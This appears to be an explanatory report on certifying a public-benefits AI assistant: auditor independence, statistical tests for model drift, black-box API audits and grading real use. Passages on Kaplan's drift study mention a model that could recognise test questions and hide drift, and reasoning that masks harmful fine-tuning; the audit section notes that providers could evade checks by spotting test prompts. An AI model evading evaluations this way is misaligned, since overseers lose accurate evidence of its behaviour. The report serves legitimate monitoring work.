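
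Desai's main criticism is that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply with the accord even if their assessments differed greatly in quality. Stricter rules would probably bring business to accredited firms like Schellman, but the criticism is right.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of that month. They set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, so the auditors are due before the standards. An auditor hired first may help write the standards, which could improve them, but should not then judge whether the company meets them.

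### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

Outside the United States and China, governments mostly leave evaluation to the companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice between the two and are counted in both groups.

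Only six of the 136 provisions are binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require a model's developer to evaluate it. Even the EU's rule does not require a third party to do the evaluation. Most of the provisions name a kind of test but set no threshold or condition for failure, so a company could run the test, get a poor result and still comply.

Existing independent checks tend to come from older regulators. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Dubai's financial free zone certifies AI systems through its data protection commissioner. A benefits agency could likewise build on the rules it already has for auditing contractors, without waiting for an AI law.

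Governments have set up evaluation laboratories faster than they have given them powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and can't compel a change. A laboratory like this can provide independent evidence, but a regulator or buyer has to impose any consequences. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which BSI contributed, assessed 24 countries and also found most of them weaker at evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions.

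The AI Office has started to define who counts as a suitable outside evaluator. On 15 July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and must be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The October report gives the office's current views, which may change. The scores are meant for evaluators of the most powerful models, but a benefits office could compare auditors on the same two criteria. It should set a minimum for each, because excellent qualifications don't make up for a financial tie.

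### Auditor shopping

The standard warning about paid auditors comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators have the same incentive to be lenient when AI developers choose and pay them.

A maker can benefit from shopping around even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the benefits assistant has a true accuracy of 89%. If all auditors graded alike, the assistant would have about a 0.1% chance of getting the 1,823 correct answers it needs to pass on 2,000 questions. But suppose they differ in how strictly they treat missing exceptions, so that their scores vary around the true figure with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its chance of passing with one auditor then rises to about 10%. With four auditors, the maker has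 about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once, and it can keep quiet about the failures.

Audits can work even when the companies being audited pay for them, as they always have at the TPC. But the TPC also has a detailed rulebook, public disclosure and rivals who can challenge a result. A paid auditor of a private language model test has none of these unless the certification scheme adds them.

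Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies be required to pay into a common fund, and that a separate administrator assign a licensed IVO to each case. The administrator would compare prices only among IVOs with adequate plans and expertise, and would pay for completed stages of work whatever the result. A company could object to an IVO with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but couldn't choose its own. Similar arrangements include the mandatory fees that finance the US regulator of company auditors.

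This would largely prevent shopping, but it needs legislation and several institutions that don't exist yet. The administrator would also be an obvious target for lobbying. A single buyer can get much of the same protection sooner. The benefits office could choose the certifier itself, deduct the fee from the maker's contract and require the maker to disclose every earlier attempt. If the office has already committed to a launch date, another public body, such as the state auditor, should choose the certifier.

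### Capture and access

Evaluators can become too close to developers even if developers don't pay them. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology who see "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, which share professional networks and views about which risks matter. Both groups may therefore overlook the same problems. For example, an auditor who is an expert in cyberattacks may not think to check whether an AI assistant understands questions from someone who writes poor Spanish.

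In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to provide such evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues report that evaluators and companies already disagree over what evaluators may publish. An embedded evaluator can see far more than a tester with a customer account, but the company controls the evaluator's working conditions. The right to publish unfavourable findings matters more here than in an ordinary test, because nobody outside can check what the evaluator saw.

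Weak access also causes problems. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor general all the requested data on time, which hampered the audits. The benefits office could have the same problem, so its contract should give the certifier direct access to the maker's records.

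Kalkar and colleagues suggest two more rules, drawn from financial auditing and evaluation practice. Evaluators should not assess a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it. An IVO also shouldn't sell advice to the companies it evaluates, because it would later be judging its own recommendations. Both rules cost little to adopt, and a buyer can impose them by contract.

### False reassurance

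A narrow test can make a product look safer than it is. Desai gives the example of an auditor who agrees to a limited scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a general endorsement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. A certificate based on a poor test can therefore do more harm than a developer's own claim, because people are more likely to believe an independent certifier.

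Advocates of certification reply that buyers already rely on claims they can't check. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad. Buyers discount every claim equally, so a company that spends more on safety can't charge more for it. Publishing test results voluntarily doesn't solve the problem, because a company that honestly reveals its weaknesses is at a disadvantage to a competitor that publishes little. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, promotes certification.

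They also accept much of the criticism of benchmarks and want certificates to cover outcomes in real use. For the benefits assistant, that might mean counting how many eligible people receive their money. This count would be more meaningful than a test score, but it also depends on staffing, advertising and the law. A certifier couldn't attribute an increase to the assistant without a comparison group, so the narrower claim about correct answers is easier to defend. The certificate should state, in the same type size as the score, that it covers only correct answers.

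### The cost of a certifier

Desai warns that expensive assurance could exclude smaller developers. Suppose two experts each spend 5 minutes on every one of 2,000 replies, at $60 an hour. Grading then costs $20,000, not counting the cost of writing questions or inspecting servers. If the certificate lasts 26 weeks and people ask 10,000 questions a week, that comes to about 8 cents a question. A small developer with 500 questions a week would pay about $1.54 a question.

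A larger market doesn't remove this difference, because the number of test questions depends on the claim, not the number of customers. Several offices with similar rules could share a test and pay only for the questions that differ. Kalkar and colleagues suggest sliding-scale fees and don't want every AI tool to need an IVO. In their example, the same model might need independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

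Papakonstantinou and colleagues expect certificates to pay for themselves by helping trustworthy companies win customers and investors. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% of those surveyed rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good, so the survey is weak evidence of a financial benefit. A small maker can't count on higher sales to cover the $20,000. If a public office wants small companies to bid, it may have to pay for the test.

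## Detecting that the released model has changed

A certificate for the benefits assistant covers one version, and the maker or its hosting company can replace part of that version the next day. A widely read comparison from 2023 showed how large such changes can be. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are six of their results, as percentages of tasks done correctly:

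| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers, a similar puzzle | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Answering questions that take several searches | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
| US medical exam | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
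| Visual puzzles | 24.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell as the way it answered changed. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the June version mostly answered just yes or no, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper checked whether the code ran, not whether it was correct. The June version of GPT-4 had started adding formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. When Chen and colleagues later removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version. GPT-4 had therefore become better at programming, although its score under the original method fell by 42 points.

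The critics also noticed that all the numbers in the first version were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". The figures in the table come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites. The critics had excluded numbers with small factors, but many composites in the revised test have an obvious factor such as 2 or 5, so it may still overstate the March version's ability. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was improving.

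The critics argue that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its capability had not. This is a fair reply to anyone who said the model had become less intelligent. The distinction matters less for a certificate, because someone who asks about an appeal acts on the answer they get, not on what the model could have said with a better prompt. But the certifier should read some of the changed answers before calling a lower score a decline, because the cause may be only a formatting mark.

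OpenAI had labelled the two versions with their dates, so developers could tell them apart. Other changes are harder to notice:

| Kind of model change | Example for the benefits assistant | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| New release under an old name | The hosting company connects the old model name to a newer checkpoint | The hosting company, and anyone who reads its change log |
| Unannounced update | The maker shortens the standing instructions | The maker |
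| Fine-tuning | The maker trains the model further on corrected answers | The maker |
| Serving fault | One group of servers chooses words incorrectly | Possibly nobody |

### Scores across a release line

A buyer could reasonably carry an old score forward if a new release usually scored about the same as the last one. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for four lines of open models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They ran five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety on three successive releases from each line, 12 checkpoints in all. Each test had 200 items, and they averaged the score over three wordings of the prompt.

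From one release to the next, scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points, counting rises and falls alike. To estimate how much of this was noise, scores were simulated for models that never changed and answered each test with their line's average accuracy. Those scores moved by only 2.22 points. The result doesn't depend on any one test or line. The average change stayed between 6.36 and 8.89 points when each test was left out in turn, and between 6.89 and 9.43 points when each line was.

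Of the 40 score changes between releases, 19 (47.5%) were declines. Qwen's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, rose from 40.7% to 65.0%, then fell to 43.0%. Fairness scores varied the most, with a standard deviation of 12.88 points, compared with 11.72 for truthfulness and 7.48 for safety.

The study has substantial limits, most of which Fan and colleagues state themselves:

- All the models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers compressed them to save memory.
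- Four of the five tests are non-standard versions, and two of those use labels derived by a rule.
- Model size changed along with the release in three of the eight steps. The average change was still 7.68 points in the other five.
- The researchers kept only total scores, not the result for each item, so they can't run a paired test. They describe the comparison with noise as a measure of size, not a test of significance.
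- Both changes in a line involve the middle release, so an unusual score there counts twice.

The study also limited replies to 64 tokens, which may have cut off some models before they reached an answer. So the 8-point figure shouldn't be applied to a large commercial model. But the study supports its modest recommendation to record the exact checkpoint and date with every score and to retest at each materially new release. The fairness result suggests that the assistant's claim about English and Spanish needs retesting as much as its overall accuracy does.

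### Comparing the answers one by one

A certifier can detect smaller changes by repeating questions. For example, it could give the assistant 500 of the January questions again in April, leaving out any whose correct answer has changed because the law changed.

| | Right in April | Wrong in April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in January | 430 | 30 | 460 |
| Wrong in January | 12 | 28 | 40 |
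| Total | 442 | 58 | 500 |

Accuracy has fallen from 92% to 88.4%. If the certifier compares only these two averages, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.884 × 0.116 / 500) = 1.88 points.

The 3.6-point fall is 1.92 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in either direction about 5.5% of the time, so the result is not quite significant at the 5% level.

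That formula assumes two separate sets of questions. The paired test, as in the comparison of translated questions, uses only the questions whose results differ, and here there are 42. If the assistant's accuracy were unchanged, each of these would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A split as uneven as 30 to 12 would then occur only 0.8% of the time, so the paired test clearly detects the fall. If the certifier tested only for a decline, the figures would be about 2.8% for the formula and 0.4% for the paired test. Both would then detect the fall, but the paired test would still give much stronger evidence.

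This is McNemar's test, published in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted it to test whether methods for running a model more cheaply make it less accurate. They show that the standard error of the difference is about √(f / n), where f is the share of the n questions whose result changes. Here it is √(0.084 / 500), or 1.30 points. Without pairing, the certifier would need about 1,050 questions in each month for the same precision.

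In one trial by Kübler and colleagues, a memory-saving method lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 points across several tests. The paired test gave this less than a 1-in-50,000 chance of being noise. They also recommend removing questions whose result is unlikely to change, which let them cut one test almost in half while keeping most of the useful questions. This saves money when the certifier is only looking for a change, but it would make an estimate of accuracy unreliable, because the remaining questions are no longer typical of what people ask.

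### Checking the measurement against itself

Some answers change even when the model doesn't. The benefits assistant runs at a temperature of 0.3, so its choice of words is partly random. Even at temperature zero, rounding errors can change the reply depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. The certifier can measure this variation with a null test, which runs the same unchanged model twice. When Chen and colleagues did this with an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions, but only 2.8% differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

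Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, builds a fuller method around the null test. He uses "disposition" to mean a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests. One of his tests has 30 questions, each worded in six ways, about whether the model turns down money, access or influence beyond what its task needs. An AI grader labels each answer as aligned or not. He checks the measurement in four ways, as one would check a laboratory scale.

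1. **Null test.** Every version of a model answered all the questions twice. Across 40 versions, the two results typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 cases, as chance would predict.
2. **Known doses.** Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful from 0% to 100%. This shows how much bad training it takes before the test detects anything.
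3. **Noise accounting.** He had the grader label the same answers twice, to separate its inconsistency from the model's own randomness. The grader caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.
4. **Bounds on undetected change.** If he found no drift, he reported how large a drift could still be hidden, for example "within 3 points either way".

The third result is compatible with Messing's finding that the choice of AI grader can matter more than anything else, because Messing studied the score itself and Kaplan studied the difference between two scores from the same grader. If a grader is equally lenient both times, much of its leniency cancels out, but not all. For example, a grader that catches 70% of wrong replies and wrongly rejects 1% of correct ones would show the assistant's fall of 3.6 points as only 2.5 points. It would show no fall if all the new mistakes were of a kind that it always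 misses.

Kaplan also calculates the smallest drift that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. If an unchanged benefits assistant gets a different result on 5% of questions in the null test, the standard error with 500 questions is √(0.05 / 500), or 1 point, so the certifier would detect a fall of 2.8 points 80% of the time. To detect a fall of 1.4 points as often, it would need 2,000 questions.

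An overall score can hide a large change in one area. In a preliminary run over seven dispositions, harmful training changed the combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for turning down extra resources fell by about 18 points. The certifier should therefore compare the assistant's answers about deadlines and its answers about appeals separately, as well as all its answers together.

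### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan's most surprising result came from Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers. He tested each fine-tuned version with this reasoning switched on and off. The table shows how much the share of aligned answers about extra resources changed relative to a version trained only on correct medical advice, and what share of answers to new medical questions were harmful.

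| Harmful share of training | Change, reasoning on | Change, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, on | Harmful medical answers, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

At a harmful share of 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have found no drift and could have concluded that any drift was within 3 points of zero. With reasoning off, the same parameters gave a drop of about 30 points. Measurements of the model's internal activity also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, so the training had changed the model all along. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off midway, hid about four fifths of the drift at 75%.

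It isn't clear why some of the drift is hidden when the model reasons before answering. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's earlier safety training a chance to take effect. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning its way to a bad answer and then concealing it. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, though that result is less certain.

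The experiment used two small open models and deliberate fine-tuning, not updates by a provider, and most doses had only one training run. The questions were also easy to recognise as a test, so a model could deliberately hide its drift when answering them. Larger models might behave differently. The result is still a good reason to test every reasoning setting that users may get. Companies do change this setting after release. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, because users were waiting too long. It reversed the change a month later after complaints, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

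Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can still have side effects. After training only on correct medical advice, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and the rate for Qwen with reasoning off fell by 31. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, but earlier research had found the same effect. If the maker of the benefits assistant fine-tunes it on correct answers about benefits, the certifier should check whether other behavior, such as refusals, has changed, as well as whether those answers improved.

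### Weekly checks without constant false alarms

Suppose the certifier runs a paired test every week and raises an alarm whenever the result reaches the 5% level. If the assistant never changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

Running 52 tests a year at the 5% level would produce between two and three false alarms on average, and staff may stop investigating them. The certifier could instead divide the 5% among the 52 tests and require each result to reach about the 0.1% level. That would bring the yearly chance of a false alarm back to 5%, but the split of 30 to 12 would no longer count as a detection, because it reaches only the 0.8% level.

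A sequential test avoids much of this loss by adding up the evidence from week to week, with a rule that allows for repeated looks. One version works as follows:

1. Each week, the certifier gives the same 100 questions to the live assistant and to an archived copy of the January version.
2. It keeps a running total that starts at 1. It multiplies the total by 1.4 for every question that only the archived copy gets right, and by 0.6 for every question that only the live assistant gets right.
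3. It raises an alarm if the total reaches 20.

If the two versions are equally accurate, both multipliers are equally likely. Their average is 1, so the total does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the total ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20, however many weeks the certifier keeps looking. If 30 questions go against the live assistant and 12 go in its favour, the total is 1.4³⁰ × 0.6¹², or about 53, which is well above the alarm threshold of 20. At 100 questions a week, a fall of this size would take about four weeks to detect on average.

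The archived copy has to answer the questions again each week. If the certifier reused the January answers, any good luck in January would count against the live assistant in every comparison. Running both versions together also means that an update to the AI grader affects both alike. This requires the archived copy to remain available, and in 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The maker's contract with the model's developer should therefore specify how long the old version stays available.

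This test is slow to react if the assistant changes late. While the two versions are equally accurate, the total usually shrinks, and after half a year it may be so close to zero that it takes months to recover. One version of the CUSUM chart, a 1950s method for monitoring a process, solves this by resetting the total to 1 whenever a week ends below 1, so old good results don't build up. The chance of a false alarm then grows with time, so the certifier chooses how far apart false alarms should be. If the certifier sets the alarm at a total of 520 instead of 20, false alarms will be at least 520 weeks (ten years) apart on average, and the same fall in accuracy would take about eight weeks to detect.

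Having experts grade 200 replies a week would cost about $2,000 at the rates assumed earlier, so the weekly check would need an AI grader. Experts could then grade the replies only after an alarm. None of these tests can detect a change in what people ask, because the questions stay fixed.

### Faults that affect only some requests

The hardest changes to detect may be the ones that the company itself doesn't know about. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models:

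- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more of them the wrong way, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes made very unlikely words probable, so a reply in English could suddenly contain Thai characters.
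- A change deployed at about the same time exposed a hidden fault in the software that compiles the program for Google's chips. As a result, the system could discard the most probable next word.

Anthropic normally checks its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments. These missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Different faults on different platforms also produced contradictory complaints, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic admitted it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised more sensitive ones, run continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

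An average score can miss such a fault when it affects few requests. Suppose the benefits assistant's accuracy drops from 92% to 70% on requests that reach a faulty server. If 16% of requests reach one, overall accuracy falls by 3.5 points, which the paired test on 500 questions would probably detect. If only 0.8% do, overall accuracy falls by less than 0.2 points, and detecting that reliably would take about 127,000 questions. But if the certifier can send questions to each group of servers separately, about 100 questions would be enough to detect the 22-point drop.

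Anthropic's routing also tended to send a user's requests to the same server. A certifier that runs all its questions through one account could therefore miss the fault, or hit it every time and greatly overestimate the damage. The certifier should spread the questions over many accounts and times of day.

A second episode, in spring 2026, had three causes, all outside the underlying model service. The first was the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code. The second was a fault that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The third was a new line in the standing instructions that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests found no harm from that line, but when Anthropic later removed instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. This closely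 resembles the invented case of the benefits assistant that leaves out exceptions because its maker asked for shorter replies. Tests of the bare model would have missed all three causes.

In both episodes, users complained before the company's own evaluations found the problem. Their complaints were useful because programmers notice quickly when code stops working. The benefits office shouldn't count on the same warning from people who may never learn that an answer was wrong.

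### Auditing a model through its public interface

Outsiders can check for changes without the company's help, and some methods are very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over many requests and test whether the average has shifted. In trials on small models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. An hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a set of 100 algebra questions.

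Researchers monitored 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open models, which users might expect to stay the same. None affected OpenAI's 19 services. The researchers asked four providers about earlier cases; two didn't answer and two declined to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly. The causes of most cases are unconfirmed, and some may have been new hardware rather than a new model. If changes arrive at random at this rate, a service has about a one-in-three chance of changing at least once during a 26-week certificate.

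Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the output text, because only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned probabilities. They look for short inputs for which a model at temperature zero gives two words almost equal probability of coming first in its output. A tiny change in the model then makes it choose the same one every time. They found usable inputs for 78% of 131 services.

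Daily checks on 53 services over 23 days detected lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice by the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. A customer who hadn't read the notice would have kept using the old name and received answers from the new model.

Some audits instead check whether a service runs the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could evade such an audit by recognising the test questions or by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the service's reply to each prompt with several replies from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the service's reply should be equally likely to take any rank among the copy's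 replies. A provider can recognise and divert special test prompts more easily than ordinary ones.

Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which can look like a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks for individual replies that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. On 26 honest services, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials, with 200 requests costing less than $0.16. These are strong results for a single audit, but at a 6.9% false-alarm rate, weekly audits of an honest service would almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. The certifier would need a sequential rule here too.

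Changes to an assistant's prompt can alter its wording even if the model stays the same. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore compares which tools a model chooses in a set of situations, because small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice. For the benefits assistant, this might mean checking when it searches the official rules and when it answers directly. The method suits a certifier who wants to know whether the model has been replaced. It is less suitable for finding a harmful new instruction, because it is designed to be insensitive to small prompt changes.

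All these audits can detect a difference, but they can't show whether the model got worse. A shift in the probability of one token could come from a better model, a worse one or a new graphics card. The audits are therefore most useful for triggering a paired test. The certifier could run the cheap check every hour and start a paired test as soon as the check finds a lasting shift, without waiting for the weekly results to add up. The weekly test should still continue, because a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would probably escape both the hourly check and an audit of 200 replies.

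The certifier will also need permission to run large-scale tests. *Testing the Black Box* reports that consumer products block such testing with rate limits, bot detection and terms of service, and that testers can't always reset a session to a clean state. The benefits office can avoid these obstacles by writing test access into its contract. The tests should run on the same servers as the public's questions, with the same instructions and reasoning settings. The maker should also keep a dated log of every change so that the certifier can match a shift in results to its cause.

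## Detecting that use has moved away from the test

Even if the assistant hasn't changed, a change in the mix of questions can lower its accuracy below the certified level. Suppose it gets 95% of simple questions right, such as which form to use, but only 80% of complex ones, such as how a student's part-time job affects the whole household's housing support. If 80% of questions are simple, as in the test set, its accuracy is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92%. If a large local employer closes and half of all questions become complex, its accuracy falls to 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 80% = 87.5%, and the certified claim of at least 90% is no longer true.

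### Reweighting the old results

The certifier can predict this fall without grading any new answers. It only has to sort recent questions by kind and apply the reweighting formula:

accuracy in use = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + …

Here a₁ is the test accuracy on the first kind of question, w₁ is that kind's share of the questions people now ask, and so on. In this example, accuracy drops below 90% once more than a third of questions are complex.

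A reweighted score is usually less precise than the original. If the test had 1,600 simple and 400 complex items, the standard error rises from 0.6 to 1.0 points, because the 400 complex items now carry half the weight. The 95% interval is 85.5% to 89.5%, which is still narrow enough to show that the claim has failed. A certifier who expects complex questions to become more common should include extra ones in the test from the start.

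The formula holds only if accuracy on each kind of question stays the same and the test covers every kind. Suppose the state introduces a heating grant, and 10% of questions are soon about it. If the certifier counts them as simple questions, the formula gives 0.90 × 92 + 0.10 × 95 = 92.3%. But if the assistant gets only half of them right, its real accuracy is 0.90 × 92 + 0.10 × 50 = 87.8%.

The formula also fails when the right answer to an item changes, because outdated replies are still graded as correct under the old answer key. The certifier has to correct the key and regrade the affected items before reweighting.

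A change in the mix of questions is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) warns that methods for detecting shifts in unlabelled data raise false alarms when a shift does no damage. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that a change in the population and a fault in the data can look the same but need different responses. For example, a sudden rise in incomplete questions might come from a new group of users, or from an app update that cuts off long messages, which retraining the assistant wouldn't fix.

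### Grading a sample of real conversations

To find out how accurate the assistant is in use, somebody has to grade real answers. A monthly round could work like this:

1. The office draws 5,500 questions at random from the roughly 43,000 that people ask in a month, and removes names and other identifying details.
2. Software sorts the questions by language, topic and complexity, and the certifier compares the mix with the test set. With 5,500 questions, chance shifts each share by at most about 1.3 points.
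3. An AI grader grades every reply.
4. Experts grade a random 500 of the replies without seeing the AI's grades.
5. The certifier uses those 500 to correct the AI's average, and reports the result overall and for each group.

Suppose the AI grader passes 90.4% of the 5,000 replies that only it has graded, which looks high enough to keep the certificate. On another 500 replies, which experts have also graded, it passes 452 and the experts pass 438. It accepted 19 wrong replies and rejected 5 correct ones, so its pass rate is too high by 14 / 500, or 2.8 points. The corrected estimate is 90.4 − 2.8 = 87.6%.

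This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the estimate is correct on average, however poor the AI grader is. Their variance formula gives a standard error of

√(0.904 × 0.096 / 5,000 + (24 / 500 − 0.028²) / 500) = 1.06 points.

The first term covers chance variation in the 5,000 AI grades. The second covers the correction, where 24 is the number of replies on which the AI and the experts disagreed. The 95% interval runs from 85.5% to 89.7%, so the certifier can conclude that accuracy has fallen below 90%. The experts' 500 grades alone would give an interval of 84.7% to 90.5%, which includes 90% and so would not support that conclusion. Without the AI, the experts would have to grade about 970 replies to get an equally narrow interval.

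The correction works only if the 500 replies the experts grade are a random sample. Showing them only the replies that the AI rejected would save money, but they would find the 5 correct replies it had rejected and none of the 19 mistakes it had accepted. They would then put accuracy at 457 / 500, or 91.4%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some newer methods can choose what to label based on earlier results, but most assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance. The replies the experts grade should also come from the same month as those the AI grades, because a grader that is less accurate on complex questions makes more mistakes when those become common.

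A weak AI grader can make the basic estimate less precise than using no AI grades. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots' replies. For a chatbot that wins half of its comparisons, adding these grades would increase the estimate's variance by about a quarter, even if the grades were free and unlimited. Chen and colleagues also analyse a tuned version of the estimate, which avoids this problem by giving the AI's grades less weight when they are less informative.

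### How many replies each group needs

If 15% of questions are in Spanish, a random sample of 500 replies contains about 75 in Spanish. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error for Spanish is about 7 points either way, which is too wide to be very useful. The experts could instead grade 250 random replies in each language, which cuts the Spanish margin to 3.7 points. The overall estimate must then weight English at 85% and Spanish at 15% to match real use.

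Even so, the margin of error for the gap between the languages would be about 5 points, so one month's sample can't establish the 3-point fairness claim. Six months of such samples would reduce the margin to about 2 points, but only for the average gap over those six months.

Detecting a change in the rate of rare mistakes requires a far larger sample. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each of two models to distinguish failure rates of 0.4% and 0.9% reliably. A random sample of 500 replies is therefore too small to show whether the model now gives wrong appeal deadlines twice as often. The experts should grade a separate sample of replies that mention a deadline.

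At the rates assumed earlier, 500 expert grades cost $5,000, so six monthly rounds would cost $30,000, compared with $20,000 for grading the original test. A small office might sort the questions every month but pay for expert grading only every quarter, or sooner if the mix changes sharply.

### What privacy rules allow

People who ask about benefits may reveal their income, a disability or their immigration status, so the certifier shouldn't copy thousands of conversations. It could send graders to work on the office's own machines and take away only the counts. Hospitals already do something similar. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) analysed 227,091 hospital visits separately at four health systems, without sharing patient data between them.

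Removing personal details can make a reply impossible to grade. If the rule depends on a child's age, the office has to keep the age and remove the name. Results for very small groups can also identify people, so the certificate should combine groups that have only a few replies.

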